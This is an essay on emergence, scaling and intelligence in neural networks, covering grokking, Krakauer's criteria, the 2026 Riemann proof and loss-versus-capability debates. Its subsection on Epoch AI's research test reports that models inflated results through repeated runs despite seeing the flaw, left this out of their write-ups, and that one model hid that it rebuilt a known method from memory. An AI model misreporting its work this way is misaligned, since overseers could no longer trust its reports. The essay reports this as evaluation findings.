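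| Modular addition | An algorithm and the units that carry it out | Reading the parameters and deleting parts | The finished network, then its whole training | Small networks on closely related tasks |
| Induction heads | A pair of attention heads | Changing the design and removing heads | A short period early in training | Many transformers, less certainly large ones |
| Quantisation model | Skills, whatever parts carry them out | Deriving the loss from the frequency of skills | The whole of training | Any data that meets the assumptions |
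| Othello | An internal representation | Probes and altered activity | The finished network | Networks trained on Othello |

These explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. The rotation algorithm explains how a network adds, but not when the jump happens. The quantisation model predicts the order in which skills arrive, and that order would be the same whatever algorithms the network used. A researcher needs the first kind of explanation to know whether an ability will work on unfamiliar problems, and the second to forecast the ability.

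### Whether there is a general law

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) says that emergent intelligence occurs only if a model's performance approaches some limiting value as its data, size and training steps all grow indefinitely. It also proves necessary and sufficient conditions for a limiting version of the network to exist. Roughly, the later layers must not magnify differences between inputs, and the layers must settle quickly towards a single fixed operation. According to the theory, designs like GPT-2 meet these conditions and designs like GPT-1 do not.

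The theorem concerns whether a very deep network remains stable, which is useful to know when designing one. But a network can have a stable limit without being intelligent. A stack of layers that pass on their input unchanged seems to meet both conditions, yet it cannot add. The theory also derives the form of scaling laws, but it does not identify which abilities a network will have.

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, come closer to a general account of suddenness. They argue that sudden skills, scaling laws and some cases of grokking arise because layers speed up one another's learning. This could apply to a wide range of networks, because nearly all have layers. But researchers must specify the skills and how common they are before they can use it to predict when, or at what size, a skill will appear. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes deep learning theory as "partially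 overlapping explanatory programs", each with its own assumptions. So far, the theories that make definite predictions apply only to specified tasks, and the one general law proposed does not predict abilities.

### From small networks to frontier models

Some findings do carry over to larger models. Induction heads appeared at about the same point in training across a wide range of sizes. Trott reports in *How a model got its weights* that when Pythia models of the same size differ only in their random starting values, the larger ones resemble one another more than the smaller ones do. An explanation of one large model may therefore apply to others with the same design.

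Trott also describes a study of how these models learn to tell the animal in "friendly lamb" from the meat in "marinated lamb". The ability appeared after about two billion tokens. In the smallest model, some attention heads began to attend to the helpful adjective at the same time. Removing such heads made models worse at the task but did not eliminate the ability, especially in larger models, where other heads served a similar function. Removing a part is therefore a less decisive test in a large model than in the network that added modulo 113.

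It is less clear whether the findings on grokking apply to large language models. The small networks were trained on the same examples thousands of times, whereas language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. Lubana and colleagues therefore doubt that explanations based on complete memorisation apply to models trained on fresh data. Havlík cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that found delayed generalisation in the training of a large language model, at different times for different subjects. This delay resembles the one in small networks, but the resemblance does not show that weight decay or a switch of algorithm caused it.

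Michaud and colleagues suggest that people could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. This might work for a narrow skill such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Abilities that come from reinforcement learning, where developers choose the problems, would need a separate estimate for that training. To forecast intelligence this way, someone would first have to list the skills that make it up and estimate how often each one is useful.

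## What larger models have achieved, and whether it is intelligence

In September 2025, Krakauer and colleagues argued that a system can have many emergent capabilities without emergent intelligence, which they take to be the ability to solve a wide range of problems with few ideas and little effort. Fourteen months later, a language model helped to prove a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859, so it now matters more exactly how they distinguish capabilities from intelligence.

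### Five conditions for emergence

Krakauer's group requires at least coarse-graining for a claim of emergence, which means replacing many detailed variables with a few that still predict what the system will do. An engineer, for example, can predict how water flows through a pipe from the pressure, without tracking individual molecules. In a neural network, the details are the weights and the activity of the units. By this standard, a high test score is not enough to show that an ability has emerged without summary variables inside the network that account for it.

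The word then applies if at least some of these conditions hold:

- **Scaling:** adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation calls for a new description.
- **Compression:** the system forms compressed representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
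- **Novel bases:** the system develops a small "alphabet" of elements that combine to encode the regularities in its data.
- **Generalisation:** abilities from one task help with different tasks.

The network that learned to add modulo 113 seems to meet the condition on novel bases, since it encodes every number with sines and cosines at five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found this encoding by examining the network's parameters, and could not have found it from the test scores.

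Krakauer and colleagues find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard the most persuasive of the claims about scale. As a network grows, its error on new examples can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again. Guth and Ménard found that the statistical pattern of the weights changed form at the peak, so performance and internal organisation changed together. The peak alone would not count as emergence, because ordinary curve-fitting can also produce one. The Othello transformer is a less certain case, since its representation of the board may rest on a large collection of special rules and so be less compressed than it looks.

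These conditions improve on the 2022 definition of emergent abilities because they concern what happens inside the network and don't depend on whether anyone is surprised. They are still loose, because the paper requires "at least some" of them in one place and "one or more" in another, and doesn't specify how simple the new description has to be.

### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed. The effect comes from simple interactions among large numbers of atoms, which nobody designed or trained to produce it. Krakauer and colleagues call this knowledge-out emergence. In knowledge-in emergence, each part adapts individually and the system takes its structure from a rich environment, as brains, economies and language models do.

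Impressive behaviour is weaker evidence of emergence in a knowledge-in system, because the behaviour may only reflect what was put in. If training fits the parameters to each feature of the text separately, the network neither has nor needs a coarse-grained model. Even an abrupt improvement proves little. Nobody calls it emergence when a computer program goes from failing to working perfectly once the programmer writes its last line.

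The distinction also weakens the comparison between larger models and freezing water. Temperature is a single number, and water molecules are the same above and below the freezing point. "Scale" on a graph of language models includes both billions of parameters and a huge body of text, and training on more text changes the parameters.

But training does not rule out emergence. The paper's examples of knowledge-in emergence include a Hopfield network, a memory network whose weights are all determined by the patterns it stores. It qualifies because a few quantities, such as how closely its current state matches each stored pattern, are enough to predict what it will retrieve. A language model could also qualify if researchers found such quantities in it.

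The more completely text describes the world, the more a network can learn from it, which strengthens the argument that predicting text requires understanding. But Krakauer and colleagues point out that more complete text also weakens the case for emergence, because less of the network's ability is new. A network could become very capable in this way without showing emergence by their standard.

### Capability and intelligence

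The paper defines emergent intelligence as the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems. People often connect these coarse-grainings by analogy. Someone who knows that gravity falls to a quarter of its strength at twice the distance can apply the same rule, with small changes, to electric charges, sound and the light from a lamp. The paper calls this doing "more with less". A system that needed a separate mechanism for each of the four cases might answer every question correctly, but it would be doing "more with more".

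Krakauer and colleagues' most concrete evidence comes from an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of associations between arbitrary symbols. Both species could learn by trial and error which set was in use, and the same kind of structure formed in the activity of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. People could also form this structure within minutes when someone explained the task in words. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated this in a language model. This part of their case is weak, because language models routinely take on a new task after a sentence of instruction. Researchers could test whether that sentence sets up a comparable internal structure.

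Efficiency also depends on which resources are counted. A child hears far fewer words than a language model reads, but evolution had already shaped the child's brain over hundreds of millions of years. A model can need a lot of computation to train and little to use, or the reverse. Two people could therefore agree that intelligence means efficiency and still rank a child and a model differently.

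### The proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its language model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 130. If the hypothesis is true, then for every *x* from 2,657 upwards the error is less than

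√*x* ln *x* / 8π,

which is about 550 when *x* is a million. Computers had confirmed such bounds for many particular numbers, but only a proof covers all of them.

The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to check that the code states the intended theorem. Two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge guided the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

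If intelligence means performance, this proof is strong evidence of it, at least in mathematics. No person had solved this problem, so the achievement goes beyond answering exam questions faster than a person. The proof is less direct evidence of what Claude can do alone, because Alpöge chose the direction of the search.

The Riemann proof is harder to judge if intelligence is defined by efficiency. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge also tried to produce a version people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The length of a proof does not measure the effort of finding it, even if 250,000 pages looks like "more with more", and Lean needs many steps that a mathematician would skip. People have also written very long proofs, such as the classification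 of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, which fills more than 10,000 journal pages. No shorter human proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists for comparison.

Another AI proof from 2026, of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, suggests that AI can find arguments people can follow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. This is evidence of efficiency if the experts found a few general ideas in the proof, but weaker evidence if they had to supply those ideas themselves.

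Neither proof meets the demand for internal variables. A finished proof does not show whether the model used a few reusable concepts or a vast collection of special tricks, and Krakauer and colleagues consider that the difference between intelligence and mere capability.

### A failed attempt at research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a method for training other models. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for the tested models to have seen it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised processors and a strong existing method to improve on, but had no internet access.

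Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous count, but it slowed training. The figure falls to 15% after allowing for the extra time and counting only the part of the method that followed the rules. Even that part seems to be copied from earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets chance produce a good score. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean. Both models recognised the problem in their recorded reasoning and went ahead anyway. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

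Newer models that had probably seen the human method did better but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, which it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several experiments went badly.

This was a clear failure of performance, but on only one task and by models older than those available in November. The models may have done better on the proofs because Lean can confirm whether each step is valid, while a training experiment takes hours and returns a noisy score. If so, the models are much better at problems where they can easily check their own work.

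The approach also looks inefficient, since thousands of dollars of computing produced no useful new idea. A fair comparison would count everything the human researchers spent, including on failed ideas, but Owen and Bye do not give that figure.

Ordinary work is a broader test of performance. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of capability. The best models can now do things no mathematician had done but still fall short at a research organisation's everyday work, so a definition of intelligence based on performance has to specify how wide a range of tasks it covers.

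### From performance to competence

Philosophers of mind have long distinguished performance on a task from the underlying competence. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use this distinction to explain why researchers reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Some infer competence directly from success, while others deny it because of how the model was built, often without saying what they mean by "reasoning" or "understanding".

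The second group sometimes commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, arguing that a language model cannot reason because it is trained to predict tokens and therefore does nothing else. This argument overlooks the later stages of training, which have other goals. It also treats the goal of training as a full description of the result. The same reasoning would imply that hearts do not pump blood, because natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring.

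This objection also applies to part of the argument from efficiency. Krakauer and colleagues see little reason to expect intelligence in language models because developers have trained them only for capability, targeting one benchmark after another. But the developers' aims are not enough to show what forms inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues also cite more relevant evidence, a study of the inside of a language model by researchers at Anthropic, who found massive complexity behind its responses even in fairly simple cases.

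Language models memorise some passages, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that their capacity for this is limited and that they produce text found nowhere in their training data. This counts against another sceptical argument, that a model only repeats what it has memorised. Claude could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had written one. In 1981 Ned Block imagined an extreme case of memorisation, a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant table. Such a table is impossible in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

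A subtler sceptic says that models succeed only on problems similar to those they were trained on and fail on unfamiliar ones. There is some evidence for this, since small changes to the wording of a question can make a model's performance collapse. But it is hard to define "similar" before seeing the result. A sceptic could always describe the Riemann proof afterwards as a combination of familiar techniques, but most proofs by people could be described the same way.

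Test scores can be a poor measure of a model's ability. GPT-6 Astra got its high score because it had memorized the answer, while the models that scored near zero on MMLU did so because they had not learned the answer format.

Millière and Buckner recommend combining controlled experiments with evidence about a network's internal mechanisms, an approach that has worked well for grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that only matched the verb to the nearest noun would continue with "is" instead of "are". In one study, researchers trained models only on sentences where the subject stood next to its verb, and the models still chose the right form when many words separated the two. In another, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and the model got worse at choosing the verb form. Together, the studies are strong evidence of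 competence in one part of grammar. Similar evidence for mathematical research would be much harder to get, because researchers would have to control what the model had read and identify what it used in a very long argument.

Millière and Buckner also doubt that an ability should be called emergent just because nobody deliberately taught it. People can often trace such abilities to the training data. For example, a model's skill at chess is less mysterious once someone finds thousands of recorded games in its training text.

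### When loss and ability come apart

The results of 2026 support the argument from scale only if scale produced them, whether or not they amount to intelligence. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, comes close to saying that scale did produce them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that the techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. He published the losses of OpenAI's models since 2022, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

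According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki also wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he forecast further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. The forecast is a version of the scaling hypothesis about abilities, and it gives a loss range without identifying which abilities will appear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a reply by Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would come at which loss.

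Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls the loss an excellent research tool, but points out that it describes a model before reinforcement learning. The table gives some figures from his post, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability index combines many benchmarks. The companies' losses are on different scales, so they can be compared only within each company.

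| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss get about the same test scores, but their models had all received the same kind of training. Models with the same loss can score differently when some are trained with reinforcement learning.

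The timing fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz reads the losses of OpenAI's models as evidence that nearly all their progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after the prediction stage. He notes that the measurements may be unreliable because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that period and the sample of code was small.

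Reinforcement learning also takes computation, so some of the gain from it may come from scale. But this is a different kind of scale from the one in the original scaling laws, which concerned only prediction.

### Algorithmic progress

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding that figure. He still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it to run experiments and produce training data.

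This is significant coming from Kaplan, whose measurements did much to persuade people that scale matters. The models may still have been large, since 10²⁶ operations is more than 300 times the roughly 3 × 10²³ that GPT-3 took in 2020. "Most" also allows exceptions, and a reader commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, infers from the price of Mythos that it may be about five times larger than its predecessor.

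To measure algorithmic progress from outside, researchers need a scale of ability that covers both old and new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and chose the values that best fitted the formula

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

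A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.09 and a slope of 2, GPT-4.5 would score 50% and GPT-5 about 75%. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year. The method assumes that one number can summarise a model's abilities, which Ho and colleagues admit is not true. Claude models, for example, did better at programming and worse with images than the formula predicts.

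Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* summarizes a comparison of models' capability with the computation used to train them. It estimates that each year developers need about a sixth as much computation as the year before to reach the same capability. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years with about 5 × 10²³. The estimate counts as "software" any improvement that computation does not explain, so it includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

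Other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16 to 60 times for 2023 to 2025, whereas an earlier study found a threefold yearly gain for 2012 to 2023. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the high figure depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could easily match them with much less. Outsiders also have to guess how much computation companies use, and Anthropic says guesses about its models are usually too high. If the overestimates have grown over time, the true gain in efficiency is larger than the calculations suggest.

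### Isolating the effect of scale

When a company releases a new model, it has usually changed the size of the network, the training text, the algorithms and the reinforcement learning together. If the new model is better, comparing it with the old one doesn't reveal which change was responsible. The same problem arises when doctors give a drug mainly to the most severely ill patients, because the drug's effect is then hard to separate from the effect of the illness.

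To separate the effects of scale and algorithms, a developer could train several networks with different amounts of computation but the same algorithms, source of text, and reinforcement learning. Differences in ability would then come from scale. The developer could find the effect of algorithms in a second experiment by changing only the algorithms and keeping the computation fixed. Researchers did something close to the first experiment for the early scaling laws, but they measured loss rather than ability, and the models had no reinforcement learning.

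Anthropic has published part of a more recent comparison of four Claude models. According to 机器之心, the models increased in size and strength and went through the later stages of training together. The largest misbehaved least often. Two of the four have published scores on the capability index, 177.4 for Opus 5.5 and 179.4 for the larger Fable 5.2. That 2-point gap is much smaller than the 10.5 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had equal losses. However, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 may have differed in more than size before the shared training began.

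### Algorithms that work better at scale

People who credit scale have a good reply to the evidence about algorithms. They argue that many algorithmic improvements help little in small networks. If so, the gains from algorithms are partly gains from scale. The best example is the transformer, which replaced an earlier design called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on research by Gundlach and colleagues, describes the transformer's advantage as growing with scale.

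It also lists the 2022 correction to the rule for balancing network size against the amount of training text. The correction matters much more for large models. If the old and new rules agree at some small scale, the old rule gives a network about five times too large after a thousandfold increase in computation.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether AI systems that improved their own algorithms could make rapid progress without more computing hardware. This would be harder if new algorithms needed ever larger training runs. In an invented example, a company uses 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and, with new algorithms, three times as many in 2026. The table gives the computation that the 2025 algorithms would need to match the 2026 performance.

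| | Trained with 10²⁵ operations | Trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 algorithms | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2026 algorithms | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |

The total improvement is tenfold. More computation alone gives a factor of 3 and better algorithms alone give 2.5, which multiply to only 7.5. The rest comes from combining them, so the share due to scale depends on which we add first. On a logarithmic scale, computation accounts for 48% of the improvement if we add it first and 60% if we change the algorithms first.

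Davidson thinks the effect is small in practice. Companies probably measure progress every few months, and computation does not grow much in that time. In his example, the new algorithms are 3.3 times as efficient at the new scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the old one, so most of their benefit does not depend on the extra computation. But he made up these numbers, and even if the effect is small over a year, it could become large over ten years.

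The Claude models of 2026 count against the strongest form of the reply, because Anthropic kept improving them without using much more computation than before. They do not refute a weaker form, in which the new algorithms work only above a scale all these models had already passed. A developer could test this by training a model with the algorithms of 2026 and only as much computation as GPT-3 used. Davidson asks AI companies to publish a similar comparison, running each year's algorithms at the previous year's scale.
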